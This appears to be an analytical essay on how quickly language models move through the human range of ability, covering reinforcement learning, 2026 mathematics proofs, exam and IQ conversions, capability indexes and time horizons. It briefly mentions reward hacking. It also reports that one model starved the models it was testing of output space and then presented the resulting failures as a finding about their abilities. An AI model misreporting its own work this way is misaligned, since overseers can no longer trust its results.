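If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a batch of 256 contains a correct one 92% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the batch contains one about 0.03% of the time, and the model almost always has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that standard training of this kind often improves a model's first attempt without improving its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, and sometimes lowers that chance.

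Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at problems. If that model first learned from human text, the training might only bring out solutions that were already within its reach, and its ability could still plateau. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the evidence as sharply divided. Some experiments support this limit, while others found correct solutions that the original model couldn't reach.

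A model can also find harder solutions as it learns. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 60%, it will complete them about once in 165. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* proposes this kind of graded training. Once a solution has passed the check, developers can use it as a training example, so they no longer depend on the small supply of excellent human work.

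### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The results of 2026 are a much harder test than problems with known answers, because no text contained the proofs. In May Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematics at OpenAI, said that the model behind the Erdős result had not invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". By August that no longer described the best results. Anthropic's Claude made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that it seemed to supply the "new real idea" the problem had needed. TechSpot reports that the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to keep going. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work afterwards.

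On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states that, for a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness" (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A code here is a way of representing information, and researchers had expected a proof to use more familiar codes.

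People posed the conjecture and did the earlier research that the proof draws on, but they may have done very little of the direct work of finding the proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) gives the share as "most". Both descriptions cover the whole release, and people could have helped more with this particular proof.

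Humans contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the prime numbers. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps, including how long a chain of constructions the proof needed. Some of the steps were in a part of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. The argument is based on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, before he understood all of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through a proof checker and confirmed the theorems with a second, independently written checker.

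Both proofs build on human mathematics, but neither model could have copied the decisive steps from a person, because nobody had found them. The models also didn't seem to need an enormous number of lucky attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding ten earlier results at roughly $2,000. Progress didn't pause at the level of the best mathematicians either. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

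These results don't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because the companies also gave their models more compute and let them reason for longer. They also include only successes, so they don't show how often the models failed. But if the models were capped at the level of the best human, they couldn't have produced even one such proof.

### When people have to judge the work

No program can reliably mark a business plan or an essay. For such work, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with answers in place of players:

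P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

Human ability still matters in this kind of training because people have to judge the model's answers, but judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A reader can recognise a good novel without being able to write one, so a model trained this way can become better at the task than its graders. The difficulty begins when the graders can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

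Suppose a grader picks the better of two fairly simple answers 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time once the answers become more sophisticated. If graders make independent mistakes, it then takes a majority vote of about 160 graders to be right 90% of the time. Progress is still possible, but each reliable comparison takes far more grading. At 50%, the comparisons contain no information about quality, and progress from this source stops. Below 50%, graders prefer the worse answer more often than not, perhaps because it is more confident or better written. Training on their choices then makes the model worse at the task, and adding graders makes the majority vote wrong more often.

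Two papers suggest that models are harder to improve on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) reports that recent ways of rewarding models work particularly well in mathematics and coding but run into difficulty in more open-ended fields. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that rules for checking answers don't extend to complex tasks, and that learned reward models tend to be vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted. Both papers make these general assessments while proposing new methods, and neither measures how much slower progress is without automatic checks.

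OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without using formal proof checkers. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Fast progress is therefore possible without a program that can confirm every step. But a member of the team told Scientific American that the tasks involved in more general AI would be more loosely specified and hard to judge as correct. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but much less often on whether a business plan is sound.

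The proofs of autumn 2026 let us compare AI's reasoning with its writing in the same piece of work, since a computer can check the reasoning but not the quality of the writing. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from AI, and many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases. Claude's written account of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the computer-checkable version. In both cases the reasoning went beyond what any mathematician had managed, but the explanation was worse than an ordinary mathematician's. We would expect this if gains are slower where people have to judge the work, but the companies may also have put less effort into the writing. A better test would give one model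 equal amounts of training on both kinds of task and compare its gains with the spread of human ability on each.

### A fast start, then a limit that varies

Results in Go and mathematics rule out a general ceiling at human level. Human data gives models a fast start, as it did for the Go network trained on human games. Models can then surpass the people they learned from if they get feedback based on what works rather than on resemblance to people. Progress is still likely to slow for a while in fields where that feedback has to come from human graders, although the evidence is mostly indirect.

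Such a stretch would begin where graders stop recognising improvements, which need not be at human level. That point could be below the best human in a field where expert work takes months to assess, and far above in one where good work is easy to recognise. Developers could also wait for results instead of relying on graders. They can score a forecast after the event has happened and a proposed drug after its trial. The speed of progress would then depend on how long results take, which has little to do with how good people are at forecasting or designing drugs.

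## How fast have language models moved through the human range?

By autumn 2026, language models could prove theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. To measure how long this took, and whether other abilities are improving as fast, we need to know how earlier models compared with people. Exams provided the first usable comparisons, because many people take them and the organisers publish percentiles.

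### Exam results in standard deviations

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published exam results for that model and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, GPT-3.5 was at about the 40th percentile and a text-only version of GPT-4 was at about the 83rd. On a bell curve, the 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the average and the 83rd is 0.95 SDs above it, so the gain was:

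0.95 − (−0.25) = 1.2 SDs

Ryan Greenblatt made the same conversion for other exams in Redwood Research's June 2025 essay.

| Exam | Who takes it | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AP calculus | US high-school students on an advanced course | 1.9 SDs |
| GRE verbal | Applicants to graduate schools | 1.4 SDs |
| LSAT | Applicants to law schools | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE quantitative | Applicants to graduate schools | 1.0 SDs |
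| SAT reading and maths | Applicants to US colleges | 0.5 SDs |

The average gain was 1.2 SDs, but the gain in calculus was almost four times the gain on the SAT. Greenblatt used the text-only version of GPT-4 to match GPT-3.5, which couldn't read images. This probably lowered GPT-4's scores on questions with diagrams. GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on the GRE verbal test, so its real gain there may have been larger.

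Law school applicants vary less than adults in general, so a gain of 1.2 SDs among them would be less than 1.2 SDs in the whole population.

GPT-4's percentile on the US bar exam depends heavily on the comparison group. OpenAI put it at about the 90th percentile. The researcher Eric Martínez later pointed out that this estimate relied on February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Among first-time candidates, he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile. Changing the comparison group moved GPT-4 from 1.3 to 0.3 standard deviations above the average.

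### How much ability does ten times the compute buy?

To turn the exam gains into a rate, Greenblatt estimated how much more effective compute GPT-4 had than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 probably used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and it was a small model trained for a long time, which reduces the compute needed to run a model but uses training compute less efficiently. Greenblatt therefore put the difference in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The average gain of 1.2 SDs then works out to 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt settled on about 1 SD, "with big error bars".

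Greenblatt found the same rate in OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each model was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming contest website, and AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought the increase from o1-preview to o1 was plausibly similar.

However, these steps measure only the compute used for reinforcement learning, not the total. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of a model's training compute. Increasing it tenfold raises the total only 1.9 times, so a gain of 1 SD from that increase would be equivalent to 3.6 SDs per tenfold increase in total compute. A company can get such large gains from small increases in total compute only until reinforcement learning makes up most of the total. OpenAI released the three models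 within about seven months, and in that time its models moved up by roughly 2 SDs on these two contests.

Progress can also be measured by rank. As a rule of thumb, Greenblatt suggests that ten times the effective compute improves a model's rank in a profession twentyfold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. The matching figure in SDs is 1.2, and both figures assume that developers also use part of the gain to run more copies at a higher speed. The two rules can be compared in a profession of 2 million people, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year:

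| Stretch | By the SD rule | By the rank rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the top quarter to 100th place | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| From 100th place to first | 8 to 9 months | 16 months |

The rules differ only near the top. Greenblatt expects the rank rule to be more accurate there because AI has historically taken longer in that range than the SD rule predicts. If so, a model could reach the level of a very good professional on schedule but take twice as long as expected to match the best one.

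### A faster estimate, in IQ points

In August 2026 another estimate put the gain from ten times the effective compute at about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. One standard deviation (SD) is 15 IQ points, so the gain is about 3.3 SDs, more than three times Greenblatt's figure, with a range of 1.7 to 6.7 SDs.

The estimate compares two S-shaped curves. The first comes from item response theory, a method psychologists use to analyse tests question by question. The chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on that person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

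P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how steep the curve is. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% as ability increases by 4.4/a. On IQ tests, that increase averages about 50 points, but it ranges from 25 to 70 or more depending on the question.

The second curve shows AI models' scores on a benchmark as effective compute increases. On most benchmarks, scores rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, with an average of about one. If a rise from 10% to 90% represents the same gain in ability on both curves, 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute.

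One objection is that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. They rarely publish a test that models can already solve, and they choose a difficulty that will keep the test useful for a while. The AI curve could therefore have about the same width no matter how fast models were improving. The two curves also aren't directly comparable, because one describes single questions and the other describes whole benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. Mixing stretches the AI curve, which would make the estimate too low.

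Complete IQ tests suggest a much slower rate. The TrackingAI project tests models on questions it keeps offline, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, so scores rose only a little over 1 SD per tenfold increase. Comparing two versions of Claude 5 gives a similar figure. Opus, the larger model, scored 130, and Sonnet scored 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much to run. If it has 2.5 times as many parameters and about 6 times the training compute, the 17-point gap comes to 21 points per tenfold increase. This comparison is rough because developers often train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which makes the smaller model better than its own compute would suggest.

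The August estimate treats the results on complete tests as a lower limit, on the grounds that AI's uneven abilities hold them down. Suppose AI takes one year to go from usually failing a given question to usually passing it, but starts improving on different questions at times spread over five years. The total score then takes about six years to climb. The speed on single questions is useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular task. But the slower speed on the whole test is the one that measures a crossing of the human range, because AI hasn't matched the best people at a test until it can answer the questions it finds hardest.

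### Placing people on a capability scale

Exams stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It uses a curve of the same kind, with a model's capability C in place of a person's ability and a benchmark's difficulty D in place of a question's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, because other models' scores link their tests.

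People can be put on the scale in the same way, as General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did in March 2026. The lab collected human scores from published papers, sorted them into groups and entered each group as if it were another model. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an s of 1.5. A group that scores 70% on it gets a capability of:

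C = 2 + ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 1.5 ≈ 2.56

The lab then fitted a straight line to the three best models available at each date and noted when it reached each group.

| Group | Who is in it | Capability | Test scores used | Date the line reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | 2 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
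| Domain expert | Specialists at PhD level | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Elite competitors or the best recorded result | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The line takes 29 months to rise from the average human to the expert and another 29 to reach the top performer, for a total of 58 months. On this scale, the top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average human.

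These dates measure the width of the human range in months of average progress. They can't show whether progress changed speed at human level, because they come from a straight line, which always rises at a constant rate. The first two steps are each about 1 unit wide and take 14 and 15 months, and the last is 2 units wide and takes 29, which is a steady 0.8 units a year. The line would still have passed through the groups at a constant rate if models had stopped improving for part of 2024 and then improved suddenly.

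The last date also lies far beyond the data. The strongest model in the lab's database was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the forecast extends the line by another 1.7 units, when the data cover a rise of less than 2.3 units above the average human. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale. In mathematics, the proofs of autumn 2026 came about a year before the forecast date.

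### Two to four scores per group

The human side of the scale is based on very little data. The average human's position depends on two multiple-choice tests. Crowd workers scored 34.5% on one of them, a broad exam called MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. One of the skilled generalists' four scores comes from a single computer science student.

Small differences in these scores change the dates a lot. Two groups of specialists took GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and scored 81.2% and 69.7%. With an s of 1.5, as in the example above, those scores would be 0.42 units apart, or about six months of AI progress. The effect is larger near the top of a test, where the difference between 97% and 99% would be 0.75 units, or eleven months.

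The top performers' position is based on two scores of 90%, one from a leading player at working out where a photograph was taken and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. In a later version, the lab moved the medallist's score to the domain experts, and moved a score of 89.8% on MMLU from the domain experts to a new group of top high-school students. Both changes are defensible, but they show that the groups' names only loosely describe who is in them.

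The lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including common-sense questions and visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the experts. The scale defines a hard test as one that AI does badly on. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests that were hard for AI and easy for humans, while experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. The lab tried filling in the missing expert scores by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then ranked above the average human, although the average human still seemed to rank too high.

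The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed the tests on which models were furthest behind people. The dates therefore apply to technical and scientific questions with definite answers, and would be later on a scale that covered everything people find easy. The lab itself warns that scoring as well as a domain expert does not mean a model can replace one at work.

### Four skills instead of one

At the end of August 2026 the lab replaced its single scale with one that gives every model and human group four separate abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark became:

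expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. Each a is the weight of one skill on that benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. This version could keep the eight tests that people find easy, because it allows a group to be strong at one skill and weak at another.

Estimating four skills takes far more data than estimating one, and the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. Without further assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills. The lab therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and generalists at least as good as average people. It also assumed that each new model in a family is likely to be better than the last. With these assumptions, every run found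 the same four skills, and the result predicted held-back scores much better than the single scale did. The ranking of experts above generalists is therefore an assumption, not a finding, but the size of the gaps between groups still comes from the data.

| Skill | Tests that mainly define it | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics questions | Above every human group | – |
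| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average humans, below experts | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers in mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | Exams from before 2024 | Nobody has tested them | None |

Splitting the single scale into four skills changed the history as well as the forecast. On the single scale, models reached the level of domain experts in May 2025. On the separate scale for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 is above all the human groups. The lab attributes this mainly to breadth of recall. A chemist, for instance, knows one part of chemistry well, while a model has read about all of it. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, PhD chemists scored 43% and the best model scored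 81%.

Such tests are also a poor measure of how models move through the human range. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. If most people can only guess the answers, their scores don't separate weak humans from average ones, and a model that has memorised enough textbooks passes both groups at once.

Six of the lab's ten runs gave the results in the table. The other four found a second solution, which places the human groups far lower on agentic capabilities and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. In that solution, models are about to pass every human group at agentic work but are still below the average person at abstract puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, probably because none of the three tests that best define the agentic skill has a human score in the lab's table. The position of people on that skill therefore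 has to be estimated from less relevant tests and the assumed ordering. Paying some professionals to take those three tests would do more to show which solution is right than adding another dozen models.

### A scale for the whole world's population

Crowd workers and PhD students are also a narrow sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues tried to correct for this with 18 scales based on the world's population, each covering one ability or area of knowledge. They gave a language model a question, a description of the people who had answered it and the share who got it right. The model estimated what share of a different population would get it right, allowing for factors such as age, access to schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

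The researchers tested the method on cases where they already knew the answer. They gave the model the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked it to estimate the result for everyone who took the same test. On a reasoning test called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions less accurate on this more varied test. Estimating results for the whole world requires extrapolating further than in either test.

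The most useful finding for measuring a crossing concerns the size of the steps. Before calibration, each step up a scale was meant to make a question ten times rarer to answer. Romero and colleagues' estimates of the real factor varied widely:

| Scale | Estimated factor per level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how much material a task involves) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
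| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension | about 1 |

An AI that climbs two levels on the knowledge scale has moved to questions that 26 times fewer people can answer. On the volume scale, two levels would mean about 1,000 times fewer people. Equal progress on the two uncorrected scales would therefore cover very different amounts of the human range. On the comprehension scale, the questions rated as harder were barely more difficult for people, so that scale can't measure a crossing of the human range until someone writes harder questions. After calibration, current models ranked higher among people in knowledge than in other abilities, in line with the lab's result.

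### A check from real work

Benchmarks mostly consist of short questions with clear answers. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work to see how they do at ordinary professional work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

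In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is a failing mark, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 designed a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

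The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the requirements were clear, than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models took the test in November and that, again, none reached the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar overall capability scores can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to doing a job.

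Models' scores differ between fields, but this gap is clearly smaller than the one between benchmarks and real work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150. At that pace, 6 points equals about four months of progress. The gap between benchmarks and real work is harder to express in months. By the lab's measure, models passed domain experts on technical questions in 2025, but at the end of 2026 they still fell short of an ordinary employee at a small research organisation.

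Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, reached a similar judgement less formally. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asked whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He answered "almost", because the model still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

### How long does the crossing take?

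The table compares the estimates over the same range as the brain-size figures, the 6.75 SDs from a weak human to the best in a million. Where an estimate depends on compute, the table assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

| Evidence | Rate | Time to cross 6.75 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.8–1.2 SDs per tenfold compute | 5–7 years |
| Complete IQ tests, 2024 to 2026 | 1–1.3 SDs a year | 5–7 years |
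| Curves for single questions and benchmarks | 1.7–6.7 SDs per tenfold compute | 1–3½ years |

Progress in mathematics provides a check that doesn't rely on a forecast. GPT-3.5, which the public first used in late 2022, got the lowest possible mark in AP calculus. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came just under four years later. The weakest students on an advanced calculus course are probably no worse at mathematics than the average adult, so models covered up to 4.75 SDs in that time, or around 1.2 SDs a year. This is close to the rate from exams and complete IQ tests, even though computers can check a model's work in mathematics and progress there has been unusually fast.

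A reasonable estimate is therefore that language models take four to seven years to go from the level of a weak human to that of the best human in a broad intellectual ability. The lower end fits fields like mathematics. The lab's figure of almost five years from average human to top performer on technical questions falls within this range, as does the gap of about five years that Yudkowsky conceded. Models can cross the human range much faster on single tasks, and on a test of recall the crossing may be barely detectable.

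The estimate depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. At a gain of 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, the estimated time to cross the human range is 5.7 years. If algorithms had stopped improving and only training compute had grown, by a factor of 4.1 a year, the crossing would have taken 11 years.

The answer also depends on what counts as reaching the end of the human range. When an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own work to AI in February 2026, the models failed every task. By November the best model met about four-fifths of the requirements for an employee's work. But an employee is somewhere in the middle of the human range, and no one has yet measured how far the best person in such a job exceeds that standard, so the remaining distance is unknown.

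## Has language-model progress bent near human level?

Language models could cross the human range at an even pace over four to seven years, or their progress could slow down or speed up near some human level. The usual evidence for a slowdown is benchmark scores that climb steeply and then level off around the human baseline, but models that improve at an even pace can produce the same pattern.

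### How a test creates a bend

Scores can't rise above 100%, so equal gains in ability bring smaller and smaller gains in score near the top. The S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the effect, here with its slope s set to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

As before, C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty. In this invented example, each new model is one unit more capable than the last, and human experts score 90%, which means their capability is 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

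| C − D | Score | Gain in points | Score if 6% of the answer key is wrong | C − D calculated from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | – | 11% | −2.1 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 | 25% | −1.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 47% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 90% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 92% | 2.5 |

Each new model in the middle of the table scores 23 points higher than the one before it. The first model to outscore the experts improves on its predecessor by only 7 points, and the next model improves by 3.

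Scores tend to start flattening near the experts' score because test writers need answers that somebody can confirm, which favours questions that experts can answer. On a test where experts scored only 20%, the same models would seem to improve faster as they passed expert level, with gains of 7, 15 and then 23 points.

Errors in the answer key make the problem harder to correct. The last two columns assume that 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, about the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, and that models never give the wrong answers listed in the key. No score can then exceed 94%. An analyst can normally undo the S-curve by calculating ln(score / (1 − score)), which turns the scores in the second column back into equal steps. With the faulty key, the same calculation gives steps that shrink from 1.0 to 0.3, so progress still appears to slow. Dividing each score by the highest possible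 score first fixes this, but only if somebody has checked the key.

### One scale from many tests

Another way around the limit is to switch to a harder test before models reach the top of the old one. The hard part is putting both tests on the same scale. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0, and a model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If that model scores 27% on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be 3. A later model that scores 73% on the new test then has a capability of 4, although it would score 98% on the old test, which is too close to the maximum to be informative.

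Epoch AI did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. The formula depends only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to zero and measured everything else from there. They left out dates and training compute, so the calculation doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

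It nevertheless rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year among the best models. When the researchers allowed one break in the line, the best fit put it in April 2024, with 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. In simulated data with a constant rate of progress, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the April 2024 break is weak evidence on its own.

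The break fell within the human range. The best models at the time had a capability of about 1.7, slightly above where the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab places skilled generalists. But the lab spaces average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts about one unit apart, so any break between the lowest and highest groups would be within about half a unit of one of them.

Pooling benchmarks doesn't remove every false bend either. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, so errors in the answer keys still make the strongest models look weaker than they are. The calculation also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them.

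### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a stronger test, comparing eight possible trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each shape to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests.

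Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are trained through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Performance jumped once when they arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

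A one-off jump could also explain why the break in the pooled index came five months before the first reasoning model. That analysis used two lines that had to meet. If progress jumps by h units and its yearly rate rises from s₁ to s₂, the two lines meet before the jump, by:

h / (s₂ − s₁) years

With rates of 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after, a jump of 0.14 units, roughly what models gained in five months at the old rate, would make the break appear five months early.

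Progress among models without reasoning training doesn't seem to have sped up after they passed the level of ability at which the break occurred. It should have if reaching that level had caused the speed-up. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4o scored 1.77 in May 2024, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 2.09 in February 2025. Both were above that level, yet the gain was about 0.4 units a year, close to the pace before the break. This suggests that the training method caused the speed-up, though two models are a small sample.

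The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

### Trends in 18 abilities

The capabilities index mixes many skills and changes whenever new tests are added. A 2026 analysis avoided this by using scales defined by descriptions of difficulty. A language model had rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks from 0 to 5 on how much each requires of 18 abilities. On the knowledge scales, level 3 means high school and level 5 means graduate study or beyond. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Romero and colleagues calibrated the same 18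 scales against the world's population.

The analysis combined the 18 abilities into ten groups and plotted the scores of 21 models against their release dates. In nearly every group, the best models' scores lay close to a straight line. On the volume scale, each level represents tasks that take a competent person ten times as long as those one level below, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length.

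The analysis based its human baseline on 183 questions from TIMSS, the international school test, and the share of 13-to-14-year-olds who answered each one correctly. Models passed a student in the top fifth between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that could be compared. The trends continued past that level with no visible change.

This is good evidence against a long standstill at the level of an able teenager, but weaker evidence against a change of pace. The analysis fitted only straight lines and judged by eye that they were adequate. A straight line can fit a bent curve very well. If progress doubles in speed exactly halfway through a period, a single straight line still accounts for 97% of the variation:

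- variation that the straight line captures: 1.5² / 3 = 0.750
- variation left over from the bend: 0.5² / 12 = 0.021
- share captured: 0.750 / 0.771 = 97%

With only a few of the best models in each group, ordinary scatter could easily hide the remaining 3%. The near-straight lines are therefore compatible with the acceleration Epoch AI found.

The scales are also least reliable at expert level, where a bend would be most interesting. No question was rated above 5, so the best models' scores depend on how reliably they answer questions below their limits. A few wrong answer keys could change those scores a lot. All the questions were text-only and models had no tools, which leaves out most of the work AI agents do. The data included no Claude models, so the true frontier may have been higher at some dates.

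### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has no upper limit like 100%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t)))

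Here t is the time a task takes people, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

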